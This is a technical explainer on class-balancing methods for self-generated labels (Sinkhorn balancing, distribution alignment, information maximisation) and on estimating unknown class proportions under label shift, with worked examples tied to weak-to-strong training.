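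With many labels and millions of images, an exact solution takes too long to compute. The Sinkhorn algorithm instead finds a smoothed solution by repeated rescaling. It starts with a matrix of predictions that has one row per example and one column per class. It multiplies each column by a number that makes the column's total match the target, then rescales each row to add up to 1. Rescaling the rows slightly changes the column totals, so the algorithm repeats both steps until the totals settle.

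Suppose four examples, A to D, should be split evenly between two classes. Their predicted probabilities for class 1 are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so the column totals are 3 for class 1 and 1 for class 0, and the target for each is 2. The first round multiplies the class 1 column by 2/3 and the class 0 column by 2. This changes A's row from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.2), and rescaling the row to sum to 1 gives (0.75, 0.25). The class 1 column changes as follows.

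| Example | Prediction | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.750 | 0.732 | 0.731 |
| B | 0.800 | 0.571 | 0.549 | 0.546 |
| C | 0.700 | 0.438 | 0.415 | 0.413 |
| D | 0.600 | 0.333 | 0.313 | 0.311 |
| Total | 3.000 | 2.092 | 2.009 | 2.001 |

The first round of Sinkhorn balancing is the same correction as distribution alignment, except that it averages the predictions over these four examples instead of the last 128 batches. It then repeats the correction until the class totals match their targets.

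SeLa first raises every prediction to a power $\lambda$, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the labels more definite. With $\lambda = 5$, the four labels are about 0.995, 0.78, 0.20 and 0.03, and as $\lambda$ grows they approach 1, 1, 0 and 0. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, every label approaches 0.5, which balances the class totals perfectly but leaves the labels with no information about the examples.

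Caron, Misra and colleagues (2020) found in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* that when they smoothed the labels too strongly, the network mapped all the images to one representation and spread each evenly over all the labels. Correct class totals therefore prevent the network from confidently giving every image the same label, but they still allow this even spread.

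SwAV applies Sinkhorn balancing to single batches, whereas SeLa relabels the whole dataset. Three rounds of balancing were enough, and matching about 4,000 images to 3,000 labels took 35 milliseconds. A batch of 256 images cannot cover 3,000 labels, so for small batches SwAV adds about 3,000 stored representations from recent batches to the matrix and trains only on the labels for the current images. In SwAV's experiments, rounding the labels to 0 or 1 worked well when balancing a whole dataset but worse than soft labels when balancing batches. The paper's explanation is that rounding makes the model converge quickly to a worse solution. Burns and colleagues also round their labels batch by batch, but they have only two classes and mix weak labels into the target, so the finding may not apply to their method.

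In 2020, a linear classifier trained on SwAV's features classified 75.3% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.5% for a network of the same type trained with human labels. This shows that a network can learn a lot from balanced labels it generates itself, but the result doesn't separate the effect of balancing from that of SwAV's other components.

SeLa and SwAV create their own labels, so there is no correct number of images per label, and giving each label an equal share is a design choice. In ordinary classification, including weak-to-strong training, the classes are already defined, so assuming that each of two classes contains half the examples can be wrong.

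Amar and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, apply Sinkhorn balancing to real classes. One copy of the model, the teacher, labels the incoming images, and another copy trains on those labels. Their method, SCALAR, keeps the teacher's most recent predictions in a queue, balances the whole queue towards a chosen target and trains on the balanced labels for the newest batch, mixed with the usual loss. The target is equal shares by default. On streams with balanced classes, the average error fell on all three benchmarks:

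| Corrupted images | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.3% | 8.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.7% | 23.2% |
| ImageNet | 38.1% | 36.1% |

For ImageNet the queue held 1,024 predictions, about one for each of the 1,000 classes. Even in a balanced stream, around 36% of the classes would be missing from such a queue by chance, and balancing still assigns some probability to each missing class. The harm from this was evidently smaller than the benefit of balancing, since the labels are soft and only part of the loss. Amar and Lindenbaum also tested the method on skewed streams, where equal shares are the wrong target.

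### Rewarding varied predictions

Asano and colleagues showed that their balanced labelling maximises the mutual information between images and labels, which measures how much the label depends on the image. For a classifier with predictions $p(x)$, it equals

$$I = H\big(\mathbb{E}_x[p(x)]\big) - \mathbb{E}_x\big[H(p(x))\big]$$

The first term is the entropy of the average prediction, which is highest when the model uses all classes equally. The second is the average entropy of the individual predictions, which Tent minimises. Maximising $I$ therefore encourages confident predictions on each example that vary between examples.

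John Bridle, Anthony Heading and David MacKay proposed this objective in 1991. Berthelot and colleagues, who reproduce the derivation, report that the three called a model "fair" if it predicts each class equally often. Andreas Krause, Pietro Perona and Ryan Gomes used the objective for clustering in 2010. *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (2020) applied it to adaptation in a method called SHOT. SHOT keeps the final classifying layer fixed and trains the rest of the network on unlabelled new data to make its outputs "individually certain and globally diverse".

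We can use the same 1,000 examples to rescore the two classifiers that showed the weakness of entropy and to score three new ones. The first new classifier always outputs 0.5, the second is always right and fully confident, and the third splits the examples in half by an irrelevant feature, also with full confidence. Higher scores are better.

| Classifier | Score, 500 of class 1 | Score, 900 of class 1 |
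|---|---|---|
| Constant, always 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Working, 88% right | 0.368 | 0.245 |
| Perfect | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| Irrelevant even split | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when the prediction does not depend on the input. The constant classifier, which had the lowest possible entropy, now has the worst possible score. The objective doesn't distinguish a correct split from an irrelevant one of the same size, so training needs another signal, such as labels or a model that already works fairly well. The last column also shows that the objective assumes equal class proportions. When 90% of the examples belong to class 1, an irrelevant even split scores higher than the correct one.

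The added term also changes training in the shared-shift model. With 60 background pixels at a logit of −0.5 and 40 foreground pixels at 0.5, minimising entropy moves the shift $b$ down without limit. Maximising mutual information moves it to about −0.03, where it stays, so all the foreground pixels keep their class.

A model that has already collapsed completely gets no such help. If every output is identical, the entropy of the average output equals the average entropy, so the two terms cancel and shifting all the outputs together doesn't change the score. Giving the entropy of the average more weight makes the score favour undecided outputs, and training can amplify any differences that remain between the outputs.

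The same remedy works for collapse outside classification proper. Liu, Davison and Johns (2019), in *Self-Supervised Generalisation with Meta Auxiliary Learning*, trained one network to invent extra labels that would help another network learn its main task. They found that the first network easily came to produce the same label every time. They called this the collapsing class problem, and countered it by adding the negative entropy of the batch-average prediction to the loss:

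$$\sum_{k}\bar y_k\log\bar y_k, \qquad \bar y_k = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_{i,k}$$

Here $y_{i,k}$ is the probability of label $k$ for example $i$ in a batch of $n$. The sum is lowest when the average probability over the batch is the same for every label.

When there are more classes than examples in a batch, a loss term that pulls the batch's average prediction towards uniform conflicts with making each prediction confident. Zhang and colleagues noted that such a term makes sense only if every batch is balanced. When they added one to FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, the error was 7.16%, compared with 7.47% without it. That difference is about the normal variation between runs.

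More recent work estimates the average over a longer period. Ma and colleagues replaced one half of the entropy formula with a term that penalises the classes a model has been favouring, based on an estimate that they update during adaptation. In their separate runs on corrupted ImageNet pictures, this change alone raised accuracy from 40.0% to 44.4% for the ResNet50 and from 53.1% to 58.1% for the vision transformer. They say the term needs no prior knowledge of the class shares, but it still works by raising the entropy of the average prediction, which is highest when the shares are equal.

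### How these devices compare with the batch median

| Device | How strictly it sets the proportions | Examples it covers | Target proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch median | exactly, for hardened labels | one batch | half in each of two classes |
| Distribution alignment | approximately | last 128 batches | shares in the labelled data |
| Per-class thresholds (FlexMatch, FreeMatch) | not at all, they only select examples | running counts or averages | none, but FlexMatch's counts presume equal classes |
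| Sinkhorn balancing | almost exactly, for the average soft label | one batch, a queue or the whole dataset | any chosen target, usually equal shares |
| Information maximisation | a pull of adjustable strength | one batch or a running average | equal shares |

All the devices except the batch median work for any number of classes, though the batch-based versions need enough examples to cover them.

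A longer window reduces the sampling error that affects a median over 32 examples. For two equally common classes, the share of class 1 has a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points in a random batch of 32 and 0.8 points over 128 such batches. But the older predictions in a long window come from earlier versions of the model, so it reacts slowly to a sudden drift.

The balancing methods also differ in whether they can change the ranking of the examples. With two classes, distribution alignment and Sinkhorn balancing add the same amount to every example's logit, so they can move an example across the threshold but cannot change the ranking. The same is true of the median. With three or more classes, both distribution alignment and Sinkhorn balancing can change the ranking. For example, if the target is equal shares and the model's average predictions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the correction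 multiplies the three probabilities by 2/3, 1 and 2 before renormalising.

| Example | Prediction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | 0.27, 0.08, 0.65 |
| Y | 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.33, 0.56, 0.11 |

X moves from the first class to the third. Its probability of the first class was also higher than Y's, and is now lower. Amar and Lindenbaum point out that their own method has the first effect, changing the order of the classes within an example. This lets the correction bring back a class that is no longer the most probable one for any example, which the thresholds in FlexMatch and FreeMatch cannot do.

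Few experiments compare class-balancing techniques under the same conditions. Wang and colleagues added several of them in turn to the same training method on CIFAR-10, with one labelled image per class, and ran each version three times.

| Addition | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 10.37% ± 7.70 |
| Pull of the batch average towards uniform | 9.57% ± 6.67 |
| Distribution alignment, equal-shares target | 11.06% ± 8.21 |
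| Distribution alignment, target from predictions on the labelled batch | 32.94% ± 1.83 |
| FreeMatch's own term for varied predictions | 8.07% ± 4.24 |

Runs differ so much that only one result stands out. Distribution alignment did serious harm when the target came from the model's predictions on the few labelled pictures, so a badly estimated target can be much worse than no balancing. Wang and colleagues report the lowest error at any checkpoint (a saved version of the model), so a run that collapsed later would still show a low error in this table.

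The results from before 2025 in this comparison come from image models smaller than current ones, but most of the techniques are still in use. Amar and Lindenbaum (2026) use Sinkhorn balancing with a queue. They cite distribution alignment as a precursor of their method, which repeats the same rescaling over a shorter window. *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (2026) includes SwAV, with its queue of stored representations, among the methods for learning to recognise voices without labels. Ma and colleagues use the entropy of the average prediction, and *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes FreeMatch's thresholds in a study of data with a few common classes and many rare ones.

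## What goes wrong when the assumed class proportions are false?

Most of the balancing methods described so far aim for equal class shares by default. Equal shares suit the usual research benchmarks, but in practice one class is often much rarer than the other. For example, a classifier that screens a language model's outputs for harmful content will probably receive far more harmless outputs than harmful ones. On such data, a method that forces an even split has to mislabel some examples, however well the model ranks them.

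### The smallest possible error

Let $p$ be the true share of class 1 and $q$ the share of examples that the method labels as class 1. Write $a$ for the share of all examples that belong to class 0 but get label 1, and $b$ for the share with the opposite mistake. Then

$$q = p + a - b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a + b \;\ge\; |a-b| \;=\; |p-q|$$

At least a fraction $|p-q|$ of the hardened labels are wrong. A perfect ranking reaches this minimum because it produces only one of the two kinds of error, while a poor ranking adds more.

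If one example in ten belongs to class 1 ($p = 0.1$) and the threshold is class-balanced ($q = 0.5$), the method labels the top 50 of every 100 examples as class 1, and only 10 of those labels are correct. As a result, 40% of all labels and 80% of the class 1 labels are wrong. At $p = 0.01$ the figures are 49% and 98%, so the labels are hardly more accurate than coin flips.

A larger batch doesn't help, because it reduces the sampling error of the batch median but not the gap between $p$ and $q$. The mislabelled examples are the highest-ranked members of class 0, the ones that look most like class 1. In a harmful-content classifier, they might be medical questions about overdoses or scenes from crime novels.

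The same bound holds for soft labels if $q$ is their average and the error is the average distance between label and truth. But a soft label can put some probability on the wrong class without changing which class has the highest probability. For more than two classes, the minimum error is $\tfrac12\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$.

### How the confidence weight changes the damage

In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor's labels can correct some of these mistakes. Suppose an example belongs to class 0 and the supervisor gives it a weak label of 0, but the balanced threshold gives it the hardened label 1. The target is

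$$(1-\alpha)\cdot 0 + \alpha\cdot 1 = \alpha$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$ the correct weak label and the wrong hardened label cancel out, and at $\alpha = 0.75$ the wrong label outweighs the correct one. The next table applies this to 100 examples, 10 of them in class 1. It assumes that the supervisor is always right and certain, and that the student ranks the examples perfectly.

| Confidence weight $\alpha$ | Target for the 40 mislabelled examples | Average target | Examples whose target favours class 1 |
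|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 10, with 40 undecided |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 50 |

At the highest weight, a student that matched its targets would get 60% of the examples right. Its supervisor got all of them right, so plain training on the weak labels would have given the student a perfect score.

When the supervisor is less certain, a smaller $\alpha$ is enough for the wrong hardened label to outweigh the weak label. If the weak label is 0.2 instead of 0, this happens once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.375. The warm-up does not prevent this, because even a student that has learned the right answers from its supervisor gets wrong hardened labels as soon as the confidence term takes effect. Early stopping might help, since Burns and colleagues monitored the student's agreement with the weak labels, which would drop to 60% in this example. Their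 negative results on highly imbalanced data are consistent with this arithmetic, but they gave no figures to check it against.

### Skewed streams of images

Amar and Lindenbaum measured how much a false target harms test-time adaptation. They used their method SCALAR, which applies Sinkhorn balancing to a queue of predictions, and gave the balanced labels half the weight in the loss. They built skewed streams from ImageNet-C, with one segment for each of the 15 kinds of corruption. In every segment, 50 "head" classes had 100 images each and the other 950 had one each, so the head classes supplied 84% of the images. Each segment had a different set of head classes.

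They compared three versions of the same teacher–student method: no balancing, balancing towards equal class shares, and balancing towards the true shares of each segment. The last is only a reference, since a real user wouldn't know the true shares. The table gives the average error on the stream over three runs, with the standard deviation.

| Speed of adaptation | No balancing | Equal shares | True shares |
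|---|---|---|---|
| High | 86.8% ± 14.4 | 48.1% ± 1.1 | 46.1% ± 1.0 |
| Medium | 48.3% ± 4.4 | 42.9% ± 0.7 | 42.5% ± 0.4 |
| Low | 47.5% ± 0.6 | 49.1% ± 0.4 | 48.2% ± 0.8 |

Speed here means both the learning rate and how quickly the teacher follows the student. The learning rate was 20 times higher in the fastest setting than in the slowest. Amar and Lindenbaum counted a run as collapsed if the final model got more than 95% of uncorrupted images wrong. At high speed, two of the three runs without balancing collapsed, and none of the balanced runs did.

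At low speed there was no collapse, and balancing towards equal shares raised the error by 1.6 points. Balancing towards the true shares also raised it, by 0.7 points, so the false target may account for only part of the 1.6-point increase. That increase is well above the variation between runs, but the 0.7-point increase is not.

In the same rows, balancing also makes faster adaptation safe. The best error was 47.5% without balancing, at low speed, and 42.9% with the false target, at medium speed. So when the speed is tuned separately for each method, balancing lowers the error by 4.6 points even though the target shares are badly wrong.

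The head classes made up 84% of the images, but a target of equal class shares would give them 5% of the labels. The bound therefore implies that if the balanced labels matched this target exactly, at least 79% of their probability would be in the wrong class. Yet results with the false target were only 2.0 points worse than with the true one at high speed, and the gap was smaller at the other speeds.

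The large number of classes probably explains most of this. If the labels matched the assumed proportions exactly, the label for an average head image would keep about 6% of its probability on the correct class, and the other 94% would be spread over 950 rare classes at about 0.1% each. The correct class would still be the most likely. Five rounds of the Sinkhorn algorithm may also not reach an exact match, and the unbalanced half of the loss pulls the model towards the teacher's original predictions. In a two-class problem with hardened labels, all the misplaced probability goes to the one other class, so it can more easily change the label. The small drops in performance in the table are therefore poor evidence about the class-balanced threshold in weak-to-strong training.

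Two further checks support the view that balancing itself prevented the collapses. SCALAR sharpens the predictions before balancing them, so Amar and Lindenbaum also tried sharpening alone. At high speed, the error was 90.7%, and two of three runs again collapsed. They also varied the weight of the balanced labels on streams with 25, 50 or 200 dominant classes. The average error was 49.7% at a weight of 0.25, 46.3% at 0.5 and 47.0% at 0.75. Each setting had only one run, but giving more weight to labels balanced to a false target seems to have done little harm here.

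They also added balancing to EATA, an earlier method that updates the model only on examples selected for reliability and variety. On a stream where both the number of dominant classes and the degree of skew kept changing, EATA collapsed in four of eight runs at a high learning rate, with an average error of 77.0%, so its selection was evidently not enough to keep the classes in use. With equal-share balancing, it never collapsed, and the error was 57.0%.

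### Skew that lasts, and classes that never appear

A uniform target suits the segments with changing head classes because the dominant classes rotate over the whole stream. Amar and Lindenbaum therefore ran two harder tests in which the same 50 classes dominated for five passes through the data without a reset. The other 950 classes still appeared once per segment in the first test and were absent in the second. The base method was EATA, and each cell gives the error in the first and fifth passes.

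| Stream | No balancing | Equal shares | True shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other classes rare | 58.1% → 78.6% | 49.3% → 48.7% | 47.9% → 43.3% |
| Other classes absent, slow adaptation | 51.2% → 44.2% | 51.6% → 48.7% | 51.8% → 42.6% |
| Other classes absent, fast adaptation | 70.7% → 76.9% | 50.0% → 52.9% | 54.6% → 37.3% |

One of three unbalanced runs collapsed on the first stream, and one of two on the last. No balanced run did.

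The harm from a false target grows with time. On the first stream, equal shares were 1.4 points worse than true shares in the first pass and 5.4 points worse in the fifth. When the other classes were absent and adaptation was slow, EATA without balancing specialised in the 50 classes that remained, and adding the uniform target made it 4.5 points worse. With fast adaptation, the gap between the two targets reached 15.6 points in the last pass, as the model with the true target kept improving and the one with equal shares didn't. The streams without the rare classes had only two runs each, so the exact sizes of their gaps are uncertain.

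Narrowing predictions to 50 classes is correct on the last two streams but wrong on a balanced one. Amar and Lindenbaum track this narrowing with an effective number of classes, the exponential of the entropy of the average prediction. This number is 1,000 if the model uses all the classes equally. On their first skewed stream, a perfect classifier would have an effective number of only about 124 over a segment, so a low value alone can't distinguish a correct response to skew from the start of a collapse. Amar and Lindenbaum make the same point about concentrated predictions and warn that a uniform target can make matters worse where the imbalance is real.

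### When the model learns a different feature

The bound $|p-q|$ applies when the ranking stays good. A false target can also change what a model learns, which increases the damage.

Evidence for this comes from self-supervised learning, where a network learns to represent images without labels. Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) proved in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* that several popular methods are variants of K-means, a clustering algorithm that works best when the clusters are about the same size. These methods include SwAV and MSN, which rewards a high entropy of the average prediction. They avoid representation collapse, but they also favour features that divide the data evenly.

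Assran and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet with ordinary batches, which covered 960 of the 1,000 classes, and with skewed batches, which contained only two (eight for one method, which used larger batches). Each image's chance of being drawn was the same with both. With the skewed batches, ImageNet accuracy fell by 17.7 points for two methods and by 11.2 for a third. It fell by less than a point for two methods that don't favor even clusters. Depth estimation barely got worse, and the features learned from skewed batches reflected shape, pose and texture more than what was in the picture.

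In a smaller experiment, researchers pasted a handwritten digit into the corner of each photograph in a balanced set, with some digits more common than others. A network trained with a uniform target did not learn the digits, because sorting by digit would have produced unequal groups. When the target matched the digits' true shares, the network learned them.

The mixed loss has a milder version of the same weakness. The table gives the lowest loss that each of two students can reach when $\alpha = 0.75$ and the supervisor is always right and certain. One student ranks the examples by their true class. The other splits them in half by an irrelevant feature, such as length, and outputs one probability for each half.

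| True share of class 1 | Ranks by true class | Splits by an irrelevant feature | Advantage of the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.377 | 0.377 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.325 | 0.100 |

On the skewed data, the loss is still lower for the right feature, but the gap is about a quarter as large. With a less accurate supervisor, the gap would be even smaller.

On skewed data, replacing the uniform target with a skewed one improved accuracy. iNaturalist 2018 has about 430,000 photographs of 8,142 species, some photographed far more often than others. Using the true class proportions as the target raised accuracy on these species from 29.1% to 32.1% and raised scores on the other five tests by 0.9 to 2.7 points. A guessed skew, in which the share of the $k$-th largest cluster is proportional to $1/k^{0.25}$, raised species accuracy by 1.0 point.

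On ImageNet, where the classes are nearly balanced, the same guess cut accuracy on the species test from 41.9% to 22.0%. This happened even though the guess was mild (with 1,000 clusters, the largest would be less than six times the size of the smallest). The ImageNet runs used a larger network, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, someone who suspects skew may lose more accuracy by replacing equal shares with a guess than by keeping them.

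### Skew in weak-to-strong experiments

Weak-to-strong researchers have tended to balance their data before training, so there is little direct evidence about what happens when the assumed class proportions are false. For example, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) follows Burns and colleagues in keeping equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers for every question.

The closest evidence concerns skewed group proportions. *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2026) studies image data in which most examples of a class share an irrelevant trait, such as birds that usually appear against one kind of background. The exceptions form the minority group. The paper varies the minority's share separately in the labelled data that trains the supervisor and in the unlabelled data that the supervisor then labels for the student.

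In their theory, which covers linear regression on fixed features, the student's error contains a term that grows with the squared gap between the minority's share of the supervisor's data and its share of the student's data, at least when student and supervisor represent the groups very differently. The supervisor's error has a similar term for the gap between its own data and the test data. Suppose the minority makes up 40% of the supervisor's data, 10% of the student's and 50% of the test data. The gaps are 0.3 for the student and 0.1 for the supervisor, so the student's term is nine times as large. If the groups differ enough, this term outweighs the student's other advantages, and the student does worse than its supervisor however many weak labels it trains on.

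Experiments on four image datasets agreed with the theory. When the supervisor was trained on balanced data, the student gained more from unlabelled data with a larger minority share. When the supervisor was trained on skewed data, the student gained from unlabelled data with the same skew, but the gain shrank as the unlabelled data became more balanced. Balancing only the student's data can therefore reduce the gain, because the class proportions then differ from those in the supervisor's training data.

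Liu and colleagues found a partial remedy that needs no group labels. They retrained the student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss that is robust to wrong labels, and average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. But when a skewed supervisor had labelled balanced data, this selection removed a larger share of the minority examples than of the others, which partly restored the original skew.

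These results are only indirect evidence about false class shares, because they concern groups rather than classes, and the basic student trained on weak labels without a confidence term or a balanced threshold. They do suggest that the target for the student's labels should depend on the supervisor as well as on the data. The supervisor may also be unreliable for reasons unrelated to proportions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) trained the weak model on clean ImageNet pictures and had it label corrupted ones. The strong model ended up worse than its supervisor for 11 of 19 kinds of corruption.

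### Which failure is worse

Balancing toward false class proportions mislabels a limited number of examples but keeps both classes in use, while collapse removes one class completely. Which does more damage depends on how rare the class is and how harmful it is to miss an example.

A student that ranks 10,000 examples perfectly either collapses to class 0 or learns to put half of them in class 1.

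| True share of class 1 | Failure | Class 1 missed | Class 0 wrongly flagged | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Collapse | 4,000 | 0 | 60% | 50% |
| 40% | Even split | 0 | 1,000 | 90% | 92% |
| 10% | Collapse | 1,000 | 0 | 90% | 50% |
| 10% | Even split | 0 | 4,000 | 60% | 78% |
| 1% | Collapse | 100 | 0 | 99% | 50% |
| 1% | Even split | 0 | 4,900 | 51% | 75% |

When the assumed share $q$ of the rarer class is higher than its true share $p$, balancing makes fewer errors than collapse only if $q - p < p$, which means $q$ must be less than twice $p$. Assuming an even split therefore makes fewer errors than collapse when the rarer class has more than 25% of the examples, and more when it has less.

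Balanced accuracy is higher for the even split in every row. *Balancing the Scales* (2025) warns that measures of this kind can obscure a model's ordinary classification error, especially when the imbalance is extreme. In the last row, for example, a classifier with a balanced accuracy of 75% flags nearly half of the harmless examples. But the same paper notes that classifiers trained on imbalanced data often do little better than one that always predicts the majority class, and overall accuracy hides that.

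The choice between them comes down to the price of a miss. If missing a member of class 1 costs $c$ times as much as flagging a member of class 0, the even split is better when

$$c > \frac{q-p}{p}$$

The threshold is 0.25 when the true share is 40%, 4 when it is 10% and 49 when it is 1%. Harmful outputs might well meet even the threshold of 49 when human reviewers read whatever the classifier flags, since a false alarm takes a minute to read and a miss could be serious. But reviewers would still have to read half of all outputs unless they started from the top of the ranking. If the classifier blocks outputs automatically, the even split is unusable because it would block about half of all harmless answers.

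Collapse is also harder to notice in this case. Users quickly complain about a detector that flags half of all outputs, but one that never flags anything is 99% accurate and raises no alarms. When the class is rare and dangerous, this is a strong reason to worry more about collapse than about flagging too much, even where collapse produces far fewer errors.

A false target causes errors in every run, whereas collapse may not happen at all. Without balancing, if collapse has probability $r$ and a run that avoids it makes no errors, the expected weighted error is $r\,c\,p$. At a true share of 40%, with misses and false alarms weighted equally, assuming an even split is better than not balancing if collapse would otherwise occur in more than a quarter of runs. At a true share of 1%, with a one-in-four chance of collapse, the even split is better only if a miss counts more than 196 times as much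 as a false alarm.

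## Can unknown class proportions be estimated?

For imbalanced data, Burns and colleagues advised estimating each class's share from the weak model's predictions. This requires no new labels, but the estimate is right only if the weak model makes as many false positives as false negatives.

Suppose 10 of 100 examples belong to class 1, and the supervisor labels 80% of each class correctly. It gives label 1 to 8 of the 10 examples in class 1 and to 18 of the 90 in class 0, for a total of 26. A threshold set to match the proportions in the weak labels would therefore assign 26% of examples to class 1, which is 16 points too high.

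That is still better than assuming an even split, which would be wrong by 40 points. If the supervisor has the same accuracy $a$ on both classes and the true share of class 1 is $p$, the share it labels as class 1 is too high by

$$(1-a)(1-2p)$$

Assuming an even split overestimates $p$ by $\tfrac12(1-2p)$. The error from counting weak labels is therefore $2(1-a)$ times the even split's error, or 40% of it for this supervisor and 20% for one that is right 90% of the time.

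Anyone who knows the supervisor's error rates can remove the rest. Let $t$ be the true-positive rate (the share of class 1 that gets label 1), $f$ the false-positive rate (the share of class 0 that gets label 1) and $q$ the share of all examples with label 1. Then

$$q = t\,p + f\,(1-p) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{q-f}{t-f}$$

In the example, this gives (0.26 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 0.10, the true share. But $t$ and $f$ can't be determined from the weak labels alone.

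### Averaging the soft labels

The released weak-to-strong code estimates the share of class 1 by averaging the supervisor's soft labels instead of counting hard ones. This estimate is correct if the supervisor is calibrated, meaning that each soft label equals the proportion of class 1 among the examples that receive it (70% of the examples labeled 0.7, for instance, belong to class 1). The average over all examples is then the overall proportion.

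Calibration depends on the mix of classes, though. Suppose the supervisor learned from balanced data and has only two outputs, a high one for 80% of class 1 and 20% of class 0, and a low one for the rest. On balanced data, 80% of the examples with the high output belong to class 1, so the calibrated outputs are 0.8 and 0.2. On data with 10% in class 1, the average output is

$$0.26 \times 0.8 + 0.74 \times 0.2 = 0.356$$

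This is worse than counting the labels. Only 8 of the 26 examples with the high output now belong to class 1, and 2 of the 74 with the low output, so the calibrated outputs would be 0.31 and 0.03. Averaging the unrounded values over all 100 examples gives 10%.

Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated. Their data were nearly balanced, so we can't infer from this whether the labels would stay calibrated if one class became rare.

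### What has to stay the same

The correction applies error rates measured on labeled data to unlabeled data. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) justifies this by assuming label shift, which means that the classes change in frequency but the examples within each class look the same as before. In the paper's example, a pneumonia outbreak raises the number of patients who have the disease without changing what it looks like on an X-ray. A fixed classifier's output depends only on the input, so its error rates within each class stay the same.

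Without some assumption of this kind, unlabelled data cannot determine the class proportions. If the supervisor gives its high output to 26% of a new dataset, label shift implies that 10% of the dataset is class 1. Covariate shift is the opposite assumption, that the chance of a given input belonging to class 1 stays fixed while some inputs become more common. A high output then still means an 80% chance of class 1, and the share of class 1 is 35.6%. More unlabelled examples would make the 26% figure more precise, but they wouldn't help choose between the two answers.

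Under label shift, the class proportions can be uniquely determined if the classes' distributions are linearly independent (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020, *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*). With two classes, the distributions only need to differ.

To check the label shift assumption, Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the old labelled examples to the estimated class proportions and testing whether their inputs resemble the new ones. A clear mismatch refutes label shift, but a match doesn't prove it, because covariate shift could produce the same inputs.

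The label shift assumption may not hold in weak-to-strong training, because people would have known answers mainly for easy questions and would want the strong model's help on hard ones. If the true share of class 1 is 10% and the supervisor's accuracy in each class falls from 80% to 70% on the harder data, it labels 34% of the examples as class 1. Correcting with the old error rates gives an estimate of (0.34 − 0.20)/0.60, or 23%.

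### Inverting the confusion matrix

For more than two classes, the error rates form a confusion matrix, whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the probability that the model predicts class $i$ when the truth is class $j$. The predicted shares equal this matrix times the true shares, so solving the linear equations recovers the true shares. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had published a forerunner of this method in 1966.

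Lipton and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the truth as the labelled and unlabelled samples grow. It works even when the classifier is biased or badly calibrated, as long as the matrix is invertible and every class in the new data also appears in the old data. But a poor classifier magnifies sampling error. With two classes, the formula divides by $t-f$, which is 0.6 at 80% accuracy and 0.1 at 55%. At 55%, a one-point error in the observed share moves the estimate by 10 points.

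Sampling error can also make an estimate negative. If the supervisor in the example happened to label only 15% of a batch as class 1, the formula would return −8%. Lipton and colleagues set such values to zero, and they skip the correction when the matrix is too close to non-invertible.

### Expectation-maximization

The main alternative uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its error rates. In 2002 Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimated the proportions by expectation-maximization (EM), a procedure that alternates between two steps until its answer stops changing:

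1. Reweight each prediction by the ratio of the current estimated share to the training share, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Take the average of the reweighted predictions as the new estimated share.

With the two-output supervisor and 10% of examples in class 1, the estimate starts at the training share of 50%. It falls to 35.6% after one round, then to 26.9% and 21.7%, and after ten rounds it is 11.9%, still approaching 10%. The estimate converges faster with a more accurate classifier, and in the artificial test by Saerens and colleagues five rounds were always enough.

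That test used two classes and 20 numerical features. Small neural networks were trained on 1,000 cases, split equally between the classes, and then applied to test sets with different class proportions. Each figure below is an average over ten runs.

| True share | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 66.8% | 64.8% |
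| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |

Both methods give estimates that are too close to 50%, the share in the training data, and the confusion matrix has the larger error. This may be partly because Saerens and colleagues measured the matrix on the training set, where a network usually looks more accurate than it is. For example, if the true share of a class is 10%, a supervisor that is right 80% of the time would assign 26% of examples to it. If the supervisor appeared to be right 90% of the time, the estimated share would be (0.26 − 0.10)/0.80, or 20%. Lipton and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the matrix on held-out examples.

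On three medical datasets with a true class share of 20%, EM estimated 24.8%, 18.0% and 24.6%. Saerens and colleagues then used these estimates to correct the classifier's predictions, and accuracy on the diabetes data rose from 67.4% to 76.3%. The true share would have given 78.3%, so an estimate about five points off gave most of the gain.

However, EM depends on calibration. Garg and colleagues show that, for a classifier with two outputs like the one in the running example, EM's error is proportional to both the miscalibration and the size of the shift. Suppose the supervisor is still right 80% of the time on each class but reports 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. EM then converges to 23% instead of 10%.

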